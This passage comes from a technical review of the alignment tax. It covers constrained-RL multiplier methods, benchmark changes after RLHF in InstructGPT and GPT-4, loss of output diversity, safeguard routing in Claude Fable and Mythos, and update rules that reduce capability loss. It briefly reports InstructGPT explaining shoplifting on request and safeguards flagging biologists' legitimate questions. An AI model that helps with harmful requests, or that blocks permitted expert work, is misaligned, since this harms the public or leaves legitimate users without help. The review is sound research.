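where the excess is the cost minus the limit and the three K's are adjustable strengths. The proportional term (K_P) reacts to the excess at once. The derivative term (K_D) reacts to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, only the standard update remains.

In the gradual version of the two-route example, a proportional term of strength 1 removes about 97 percent of the swing in each cycle. The probability p settles at 0.25, so the final policy earns the full 7. This works because the policy changes slowly. An agent that jumped straight to the best policy for each value of the multiplier would still switch between the routes.

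Stooke and colleagues report that proportional control improved the Pareto frontier on DoggoGoal2. Their frontier plots final reward against total violations during training, so a learner can improve on it by breaking the limit less often on the way to the same final policy. That is valuable if a real robot is doing the learning, since each violation may damage something, but it doesn't reduce the alignment tax. Showing a smaller tax would require a final policy that earns more reward at the same cost.

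Their experiments on DoggoButton1 give some evidence of this. The standard update with a high K_I of 0.1 removed the oscillations, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the final reward. Proportional control with a K_I of 0.001 damped most of the oscillations and kept the reward high on the same task with the same limit, so the loss from the high setting was avoidable. The standard update at 0.001 also avoided this loss but oscillated, so the clearest benefit of proportional control over a well-chosen standard update was safer training.

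Even the units of reward can affect the result. Multiplying every reward in the two-route example by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the correct λ from 4 to 40. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, the agent takes the risky route for 54 rounds instead of six before λ is high enough to stop it. Stooke and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on PointGoal1 and nearly eliminated it by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

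### Disturbance rejection

The policy keeps changing while λ is being adjusted to control its cost, so a setting that works early in training may fail later. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique for controlling machines with unpredictable behavior. ADRC treats everything that moves the cost, apart from λ, as one unknown disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the update to λ compensates for it.

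The method also lowers its target gradually. If the cost starts at 75 and the limit is 25, the target might be 62 after ten units of time and 27 after fifty. This avoids the sudden jump in λ that a large initial excess would cause. Once the target reaches the limit, the formula has the same three terms as PID control. It then differs only in the strengths of those terms, which depend partly on the observer's setting and which the method adapts during training.

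Zhang and colleagues report up to 74 percent fewer safety violations. That figure matches the best result in their test of different control strengths on the RacecarGoal task. In that test, PPO exceeded the limit in 79 percent of training with PID control and 20 percent with ADRC. In the main comparison on the same task, ADRC reduced the rate from 72 to 47 percent with PPO, but only from 73 to 71 percent with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience.

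All these numbers describe training. For finished policies, Zhang and colleagues give results on the Swimmer velocity task. With TRPO, replacing PID control with ADRC raised the reward from 28.7 to 36.3 and lowered the cost from 21.3 to 19.0, which does mean a smaller tax. With PPO, the same change lowered the reward from 30.1 to 29.4 and the cost from 22.4 to 16.8. That could be a move along the same frontier, trading a little reward for more safety.

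The TRPO result is also less certain because Swimmer scores vary widely. In experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO with PID control scored 67 ± 47 on a Swimmer velocity task. Confirming a gain of less than 8 takes many runs.

### Quadratic penalties and CSPO

The two-route agent has trouble because L is a straight line in p, so its highest point is always at one end. An augmented Lagrangian bends the line by subtracting a further penalty, ½ρ × (excess)², where ρ sets its strength. With λ = 3.85 and ρ = 1, the highest point is at p = 0.40. The update then raises λ to 4.00, which moves the highest point to exactly p = 0.25, where it stays. Every later policy earns 7 at a cost of 0.25, so one update removes the learner's entire loss. In the monitoring problem, the penalty would also break the tie by favoring policies that spend exactly a third of the time at each site.

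Neural networks are harder to train than this. Belouadah and colleagues point out that ρ controls both the penalty and the growth of λ, so with noisy data a large ρ can cause new oscillations. Their own method, CSPO, starts from the smallest change to the network's weights that would bring the cost back to the limit. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit. If a unit change in the network's weights can lower the cost by 5, the shortest way back has a length of 2. If it can lower the cost by only 0.5, the length is 20. When the excess is g and a unit change can lower the cost by s, CSPO temporarily raises the multiplier from λ to

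λ + αg/s²,

where α is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. This is in effect proportional control with a strength that depends on s. It switches off when the cost is within the limit, and Belouadah and colleagues proved that it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

The experiments compare several updates over 10 million training steps each, with a limit of 25. APPO is a version of PPO with a quadratic penalty. Recovery time is the average number of training rounds a learner needed to get back under the limit after exceeding it.

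| Task and measure | Standard update | PID control | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton, reward at cost | 9.1 at 24.1 | 1.4 at 24.0 | 9.0 at 25.2 | 10.2 at 24.4 |
| PointButton, recovery time | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Ant, reward at cost | 3,134 at 24.3 | 3,190 at 25.3 | 2,961 at 24.5 | 3,232 at 24.5 |
| Ant, recovery time | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah, reward at cost | 1,841 at 24.6 | 2,798 at 24.2 | 1,771 at 23.1 | 2,008 at 15.5 |
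| HalfCheetah, recovery time | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper, reward at cost | 607 at 22.6 | 1,579 at 21.4 | 1,230 at 23.6 | 1,692 at 7.1 |
| Hopper, recovery time | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Fast recovery and high reward often don't go together. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, APPO recovered fastest but had the lowest reward. FOCOPS, another multiplier method, had the highest reward within the limit, 2,871, but took an average of 36 rounds to recover. On Ant, CSPO cut the recovery time from 14 rounds to about 5, but it exceeded the limit about as many times as the standard update, and its reward was 3 percent higher, a difference within the uncertainty.

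PID control had opposite effects on two tasks. At nearly the same cost as the standard update, it earned about 50 percent more reward on HalfCheetah and 85 percent less on PointButton. The task and cost limit were the same within each comparison, so both differences come from the learner. They fit Spoor and colleagues' finding that no update is consistently best.

CSPO's largest gain over the standard update was on Hopper, where it earned nearly three times the reward at a third of the cost. But in longer training runs by Spoor and colleagues, the standard update reached a reward of 1,683 within the same cost limit. Short training or poor settings may therefore explain much of the loss that CSPO avoided. CSPO's low cost is still an advantage, though the benchmark's scoring ignores it.

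Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for the two kinds of task, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running, but list a single configuration for each competing method, which may favor CSPO. When λ started at 0.1, CSPO became too cautious early on, earned less reward and left part of the permitted cost unused. Starting values between 0.001 and 0.05 led to similar final results. The standard update was more sensitive to the starting value.

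### A multiplier for every state

A state-wise limit can increase the part of the tax that comes from the task, because it stops an agent from offsetting danger in one situation with caution in another, as a limit on average cost allows. In the two-route example with a sign at the fork, the best reward under the average limit was 8.5. If the limit of 0.25 applies separately to each kind of day, then on days when the risky route has a cost of 2, the agent can take it only an eighth of the time, and the best reward falls to 8.25.

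Each state then needs its own multiplier. With continuous positions and speeds there are infinitely many states, so a second neural network has to learn the multiplier as a function of the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier for a dangerous state, it may also raise it for safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network may lose the high multiplier it had learned there.

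Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty and changes how the multiplier network learns. The usual approach adjusts the network's weights to raise the multiplier wherever the limit is broken, which can change the multipliers of other states by unpredictable amounts. ALaM first calculates the multiplier each sampled state should have, max(0, λ + ρ × excess), and then trains the network to reproduce those values. Zhang and colleagues proved that ideal versions of these updates lead to an optimal policy. Their proof assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and the constrained quantity a convex one, which rules out the non-convexity that makes neural networks hard to train.

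In tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM combined high reward with low cost over the last tenth of training. This is evidence that it reaches a better final trade-off than the other multiplier methods, all of which used the same base algorithm, SAC. The size of the advantage is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues rescaled each task's results from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best before averaging across tasks, which makes small and large differences look alike. SAC may also be a weak base algorithm, since it did worse than PPO in the one frontier comparison by Spoor and colleagues.

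In a narrower experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network in the usual way. Oscillations increased, and the agents did worse on both reward and safety. The robots, tasks and limits were the same, so the part of the tax that ALaM's training method removed had come from the learner.

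## Capability losses and gains after RLHF in released models

The robot benchmarks report reward and cost separately, but RLHF combines everything the raters care about into one predicted reward. To find an alignment tax, researchers have to compare a model's test scores before and after RLHF, and few such comparisons exist for the models people use.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains one of the oldest and most detailed comparisons of a model before and after RLHF. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked outputs for RLHF, which used PPO, the algorithm from the robot benchmarks. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but RLHF lowered scores on several public tests. To counter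 this, the researchers also trained a version that replayed ordinary pretraining text during RLHF.

The table gives scores out of 100 for the models with 175 billion parameters. The prompts included a few worked examples except where noted.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
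| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Adding pretraining text to RLHF training recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the losses on translation and on DROP with examples in the prompt. The raters, the customers' prompts and the reward model stayed the same, so the model could learn to follow instructions without the part of the loss that was recovered. That part looks like forgetting, which the broader training data prevented.

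On DROP without examples, replay recovered only 2 of the 14 lost points. Most of that loss was already present after SFT. But a few worked examples brought the model within 2 points of GPT-3, so it still had most of the ability. The scoring method may explain some of the remaining gap, because DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with the target. If the target is "25 to 44", the correct answer "People aged 25 to 44 came second" scores 60 out of 100. A model that has learned to reply in sentences can therefore lose points without getting worse at arithmetic.

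Raising the KL penalty worked less well than replay. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference copy. The losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the model's reward dropped sharply. A likely reason the losses remained is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the customers' prompts. Only 2.6 percent of those prompts were questions about a supplied text, so the model could get worse at them without increasing the penalty much.

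### What the repair cost

Replay reduced the performance part of the alignment tax but added to the computing part, roughly doubling the training time of the RLHF stage. Even with replay, the final RLHF run used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, or replay, undid some of the gain in truthfulness, which was one of Ouyang and colleagues' alignment goals. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25 percent of questions. RLHF alone raised this to 75 percent, and RLHF with replay raised it to 69 percent. When the prompt also told the model to admit uncertainty, GPT-3 scored 24 percent, RLHF alone 59 percent, and RLHF with replay 32 percent. Raters' preferences hardly changed with replay, which is why Ouyang and colleagues could report that it did not compromise them.

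The capability losses in InstructGPT, the best-known example of an alignment tax, came from training it to follow instructions rather than to refuse dangerous requests. The contractors prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, and the model usually did as it was told, even when a user asked how to shoplift.

### GPT-4's exam scores

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, did have safety training, which included an additional reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI compared the pretrained model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score rose from 73.7 to 74.0 percent, and OpenAI concluded that post-training (all the training after pretraining) had not substantially changed the model's capability.

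The average conceals large changes in both directions. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15.

| Exam | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

Many of these changes could be due to chance. The drop in microeconomics amounts to four questions, and the gain on AMC 12 to three. The loss of 3.2 points on the medical exam is harder to attribute to chance, because it means about 35 more wrong answers. OpenAI's average gives a 25-question exam the same weight as one with 1,080 questions. Weighting by the number of questions turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2, which still suggests that the overall change was tiny.

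Safety training may have reduced capability even when the overall change is tiny, because gains from instruction training can offset losses from refusal training when the baseline is a pretrained model. OpenAI reduced this problem by giving both models a worked example of the exam format, and it left out essay questions because its method of testing them favored a model that follows instructions. But separating the two effects would require exam scores for a version without the refusal training, which OpenAI did not publish.

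### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Post-training did make GPT-4 less calibrated, a loss that exam scores don't measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. OpenAI grouped GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions by the probability the model had assigned to them and compared that probability with each group's accuracy. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was significantly less so.

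Accuracy can stay the same while calibration gets worse. If training raises the probability of the model's most likely answer from 70 to 95 percent without changing which answer that is, the model gets the same questions right, but anyone who uses the probability to decide when to check an answer is worse off.

The size of the calibration loss depends on how researchers ask for the model's confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's confidence was much better calibrated when the model stated it in words than when researchers used the probabilities of its answers, even after temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. If RLHF had only made a well-calibrated model uniformly overconfident, temperature scaling should have corrected nearly all of the error. It did not, so the change was probably more complicated. But GPT-4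 could still usefully estimate its own reliability after post-training.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) classes the instruction-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 2 model as well calibrated on easy science questions and mathematics, so not every tuned model ends up badly calibrated. But without scores from before the tuning, we can't tell whether it helped or hurt calibration.

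### Fewer different answers

Post-training can also make a model give much the same answer every time, which researchers call mode collapse. This can make repeated tries less useful, even on problems with a single correct solution. Suppose one model has an independent 30 percent chance of solving any problem on each try, and another always solves the same 30 percent of problems and always fails the rest. Both score about 30 percent on a benchmark that allows one try. Over ten tries, the first model solves about 97 percent of problems at least once, while the second still solves only 30 percent.

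*PRISM* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to find better solutions, and that improvement stalls when a model keeps producing versions of the same one. A loss of variety in one round of training can therefore make later rounds less effective.

Studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40 to 79 percent of TruthfulQA questions, aligned models' repeated answers all had essentially the same meaning. Some of this uniformity is desirable, because many of those questions have one true answer and developers want the model to give it every time.

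Differences in training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. Output diversity fell most sharply during SFT in the version whose SFT examples came from only two other models, and during DPO in the version with broader examples from many sources, which suggests that the data determined where the largest drop occurred.

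The paper also distinguished the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. On some tasks, answers became less varied almost entirely because errors disappeared, which is an improvement. On others, they became less varied mostly because correct answers grew more alike, and only this loss counts as alignment tax. A drop in a general diversity score combines both losses.

Fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the human answers they should resemble, and that SFT can bring a model closer to the human level of variety whether it starts above or below it. Preference training is more consistently associated with narrowing than SFT is.

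### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers it plausible that the variety of a model's outputs falls partly because training switches from imitating a range of text to maximizing a reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss to the raters instead. People tend to like familiar, easily processed text, so they favor the more typical of two equally good answers.

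To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a pretrained model gave it. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. According to the fitted model, an answer whose average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) was higher by 1 would be rated more helpful in about 64 percent of comparisons.

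They then worked out what RLHF does with such ratings. Suppose the reward for an answer y is its true value plus α log π₀(y), where π₀ is the pretrained model and α measures the raters' preference for typical text. The policy that maximizes this reward minus the usual KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^γ × exp(true value / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The second factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the first affects their relative shares. If raters have no preference for typical text, γ is 1 and the answers keep their original proportions. An ideal learner would then lose no variety among them, however strongly it optimized for reward. If γ is 3, three equally good jokes with original shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent end up with 78, 17 and 5 percent.

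In the formula, α is part of the training signal and β is part of the learner. Raising β weakens the effect of the raters' bias, but also of everything else they wanted. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because systematic bias does not average out.

It is less certain how much narrowing this explains. The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, but the experiment measured it per token. For a 100-token answer, the measured preference corresponds to an α of about 0.006. With a β of 0.02, the usual value for InstructGPT, γ would be roughly 1.3, and the shares of the three jokes would change only to 55, 28 and 17 percent. The effect would be larger for short answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. If typical answers are clearer, some of what counts as bias in the formula is sensible judgment.

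*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also provides evidence that the signal contains unwanted preferences. It traces reward models' bias toward features such as length and lists to patterns in the preference data. It proposes correcting this without changing the learner, by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is marked as worse.

Much of the variety also survives RLHF and can be recovered by changing the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this increased measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and in one comparison diversity reached about two-thirds of the pretrained model's level. The probabilities may contribute little to this gain. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 on a four-point scale when models wrote one at a time,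 2.93 when they wrote a list, and 3.01 when they wrote a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the probability prompt had no advantage over asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possible answers in 100 attempts when asked for all of them, compared with 78 percent with the original version of the probability prompt.

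The alignment tax is smaller than the usual tests suggest when a user can ask for a list, but it remains when the user asks for one story.

### Fable and Mythos

Newer models allow a different comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available. When its safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, they often send it to an older, less capable model. Vetted specialists can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes these scores:

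| Domain and test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | Not given |
| Many disciplines (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 74.2% | Not given |
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% |
| Cybersecurity (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% |
| Protein design | Not given | 85.1% |

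Only the scientific research test has a score for both, and the difference is 0.7 points. Anthropic's table gives no margin of error, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, diverting flagged requests to older models could easily explain it. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than those models, scored 58.7 percent on the same test. If the older models score no higher and the diverted tasks are of average difficulty, diverting about 4 percent of the tasks would be enough to cause the whole loss.

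This arrangement closely resembles the sorter that divides requests between a cautious model and an unrestricted one, and the small loss in general scientific work is what we would expect from that argument. The loss is concentrated among particular users, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the safeguards flag. A weaker model answers those questions, but this barely changes the average over all scientific tasks.

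Comparing Fable with Mythos measures only the effect of filtering requests while people use the model. It cannot measure what safety training did to the model, because the two share the same weights. If that training made the model worse at chemistry, both versions are equally worse, and the comparison doesn't show the loss. Measuring that part of the tax requires a helpful-only model as the baseline.

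Earlier generations have the same limitation. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model in their system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, says Fable trails Mythos "by a hair" in the card's coding results. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong forum review of the next system card, describes Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added.

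Anthropic reports that an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false alarms. If the safeguards still catch the same dangerous requests, the earlier version had imposed a loss that safety did not require, and a more accurate filter recovered it without any change to the model. The programs through which security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions instead change the task, because they give the system new information about who is asking, like the professional credential in the example of the dangerous chemical.

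A third kind of change, loosening the requirement itself, is easy to mistake for technical progress. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 permits some searches for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked. Fable 5.1 should therefore do better at security work even if its filter is no more accurate.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's table shows why published scores are hard to use for this purpose. The three tests in cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards should have the largest effect, have scores only for Mythos 5.2. For Opus 5.5, the same three rows give results without safeguards. These choices are sensible for showing what the underlying models can do, but they leave out the scores with safeguards that the comparison needs.

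Comparing models across companies does not fill the gap. Ulurmak and Kurban note that developers test their models differently, allow different numbers of attempts and judge answers in different ways. They add that a system card is good evidence of a developer's stated procedure but not independent evidence of how its model compares with others. On CyScenarioBench, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks.

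The tests may also be too easy to reveal a loss. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped distinguishing among the best models. GPT-4 answered 98 percent of the AP Biology questions correctly before RLHF and 97 percent afterward, a difference of one question. A test that easy could miss a substantial loss on harder biology questions.

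## Experiments that change the update rule

Experiments on small open models can be more controlled than comparisons of released models. Researchers keep the model and the safety goal largely fixed and change how training updates the weights. Any gain in capability at the same level of safety then comes from the learner.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared many such rules on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data. They first tuned the model to follow instructions, then trained this baseline on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and they trained the model on those answers.

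As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell too.

The researchers tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, penalizing changes to the outputs, and LoRA. Each method reduced the forgetting, but each also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from model averaging, which needs no further training:

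θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ is the model's weights before RLHF, θ₁ is its weights after RLHF, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the two are averaged. Each value of α gives a different model, and together these models formed a better frontier than nearly every other method. In separate tests with PPO, averaging also beat KL penalties of three different strengths.

Replay worked less well for Lin and colleagues than it had for InstructGPT. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on translation and common sense. A likely reason is that the replay sets may have contained little text that exercises a particular ability. Even the largest set, about 1.6 billion tokens, was only about 0.13 percent of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. (The paper gives shares of 0.01 and 0.03 percent,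 which don't fit its token counts.)

### Why averaging can improve both scores

Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for why averaging two networks can work, based on a simplified classifier that adds up n weak clues, each of which sometimes fails. If two such classifiers do similar tasks and share m clues, their average is as accurate as a single classifier with 2n²/(n + m) clues. With 20 clues each and 10 in common, the average performs like a classifier with about 27 clues. If they share all 20, averaging gains nothing. For unrelated tasks, averaging neither helps nor hurts in this simplified setting.

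If this explanation is right, averaging the early layers should help, because they represent basic features of words that any language task can use. The researchers tested this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaging one group at a time. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 raised both the reward and the test scores, and the pattern also held for models trained with DPO and PPO. This is good evidence that some of the tax came from the learner, because the same network with different weights could do better on both measures. The model RLHF produced was therefore below the true Pareto frontier.

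Lin and colleagues then chose a separate α for each group of layers. They applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These gains are small, but a second model also improved on every measure. The win rate mostly reflects helpfulness, so the result is only weak evidence about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Some of the tax remained, and Lin and colleagues leave its theoretical minimum an open question.

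### Merging at every step

Averaging once, after training, did not come free in a later study. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found that it restored benchmark scores but substantially lowered ratings of the model's conversation. They therefore moved the merging inside the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Where the standard optimizer, AdamW, would change the weights by Δ, one version of theirs changes them by

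(1 − α) F(Δ) + α F(τ).

The vector τ is the total change that SFT made to the pretrained weights, and F sets a random selection of entries to zero. Lu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two related algorithms. It achieved higher preference ratings than AdamW and lost less on the benchmarks, so the preference data did not require all of the loss that AdamW caused.

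Reduced forgetting may not explain all of the gain. The term in τ is the same at every step, regardless of the current weights, so it pushes them farther in the direction SFT had already taken rather than pulling them back toward the SFT model. Some of the gain could therefore come from what is in effect extra instruction tuning.

### Removing part of each safety update

Sun and colleagues intervene in the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a loss rises fastest. Before a safety update, they compute gradients on two small sets of general examples, 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. They convert these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix U. Then they replace the safety gradient g with

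g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

which removes whatever part of g lies along the protected directions. The weights change by −ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a network has only two weights. Its capability gradient is (3, 4), which scales to a protected direction of (0.6, 0.8) at length 1, and its safety gradient is (2, −4). An ordinary step with η = 0.01 lowers the safety loss by about 0.20 but raises the capability loss by about 0.10. The overlap between the safety gradient and the protected direction is 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2. Projection subtracts −2 times (0.6, 0.8) from the safety gradient, which leaves (3.2, −2.4). With the same η, a step along this new gradient lowers the safety loss by about 0.16, four-fifths of the original reduction, and leaves the capability loss unchanged to a first approximation.

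The formula projects the gradient even when an ordinary step would not damage capability. With a safety gradient of (4.4, −0.8), an ordinary step would lower the safety loss by 0.20 and the capability loss by 0.10. Projection turns this gradient into (3.2, −2.4) as well, which removes the capability improvement. A rule that projected only when the two goals conflicted would keep it.

The protected directions change as the weights move, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 steps during DPO. In one DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they computed the directions only once. The model then answered 1.50 percent of SimpleQA's short factual questions, compared with 1.57 percent after ordinary DPO and 3.35 percent with regular recomputation. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that protecting sensitive directions only at the start is not enough.

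### What projection recovered

For safety training, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The WildChat column gives the share of toxic conversations in which the model refused. IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

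| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.59 | 15.80 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.87 | 59.40 | 43.25 | 69.00 | 0.28 |
| With weight averaging | 83.29 | 36.00 | 62.11 | 70.21 | 1.04 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.73 | 17.60 | 59.15 | 66.71 | 4.05 |
| With projection | 94.48 | 45.80 | 57.67 | 70.00 | 3.28 |

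Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points that ordinary training lost on IFEval, but it left the model less safe than ordinary training did. To see whether projection only traded safety for capability, we can compare it with a system that sends each request at random to either the starting model or the ordinary safety-trained model. To match projection's WildChat score, this system would need to use the starting model for 31 percent of requests, and it would then score about 51 on IFEval and about 86 on StrongReject. Projection did better on both, so at least part of the IFEval loss was avoidable. Weight averaging also did better than this kind of system, but mixing in general data did not, because it lost nearly all of the improvement on WildChat.

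The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are clearer. Ordinary training lowered its IFEval score from 64.33 to 51.94, and projection brought it back to 63.96. Its StrongReject score was slightly higher with projection (97.14 against 95.53) and its WildChat score slightly lower (63.60 against 65.80). Nearly all of the loss in instruction following therefore came from the learner. MMLU is an exception, since projection lowered that score by a further 1.5 points.

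Projection reduces the alignment tax but makes training slower. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes when general data was mixed in instead.

### An average that depends on one tiny score

Sun and colleagues also average the percentage change from the starting model across ten tests. For Llama after SFT and DPO, the average gain is 19.74 percent with ordinary training and 32.98 percent with projection. This difference comes from SimpleQA, where the starting model answered only 1.90 percent of questions correctly. Ordinary training lowered that score to 0.28 percent, an 85 percent loss, and projection raised it to 3.28 percent, a 73 percent gain. This three-point gap on one test adds almost 16 points to projection's advantage in the average, more than the whole difference of about 13.

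Without SimpleQA, ordinary training has the higher average relative gain, 31.4 percent to 28.6 percent for projection. That ranking is no more reliable, because it depends on WildChat, where a rise from 15.8 to 59.4 counts as a gain of 276 percent. Without either test, projection leads again, 8.4 percent to 0.8 percent. Sun and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the average alone. Relative change is a poor measure for tests where scores start near zero, and this average also combines gains in safety with losses in capability, which the concept of an alignment tax is meant to separate.

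### The dispute over LoRA

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, LoRA often damaged what the model already knew, even though it leaves the original weights fixed.

| Model and training | IFEval, all weights trained | IFEval, LoRA | StrongReject, all weights trained | StrongReject, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 57.12 | 51.20 | 97.27 | 96.62 |
| Llama, DPO | 41.22 | 58.99 | 97.66 | 87.35 |
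| Llama, SFT then DPO | 43.25 | 16.82 | 99.87 | 99.93 |
| Qwen, SFT | 57.30 | 51.39 | 90.48 | 95.54 |
| Qwen, DPO | 63.22 | 61.55 | 63.60 | 68.96 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 51.94 | 29.39 | 95.53 | 100.00 |

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same two models. They trained the models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. The WildJailbreak score is the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded, so lower is better. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10, and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

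| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Llama, all weights trained | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
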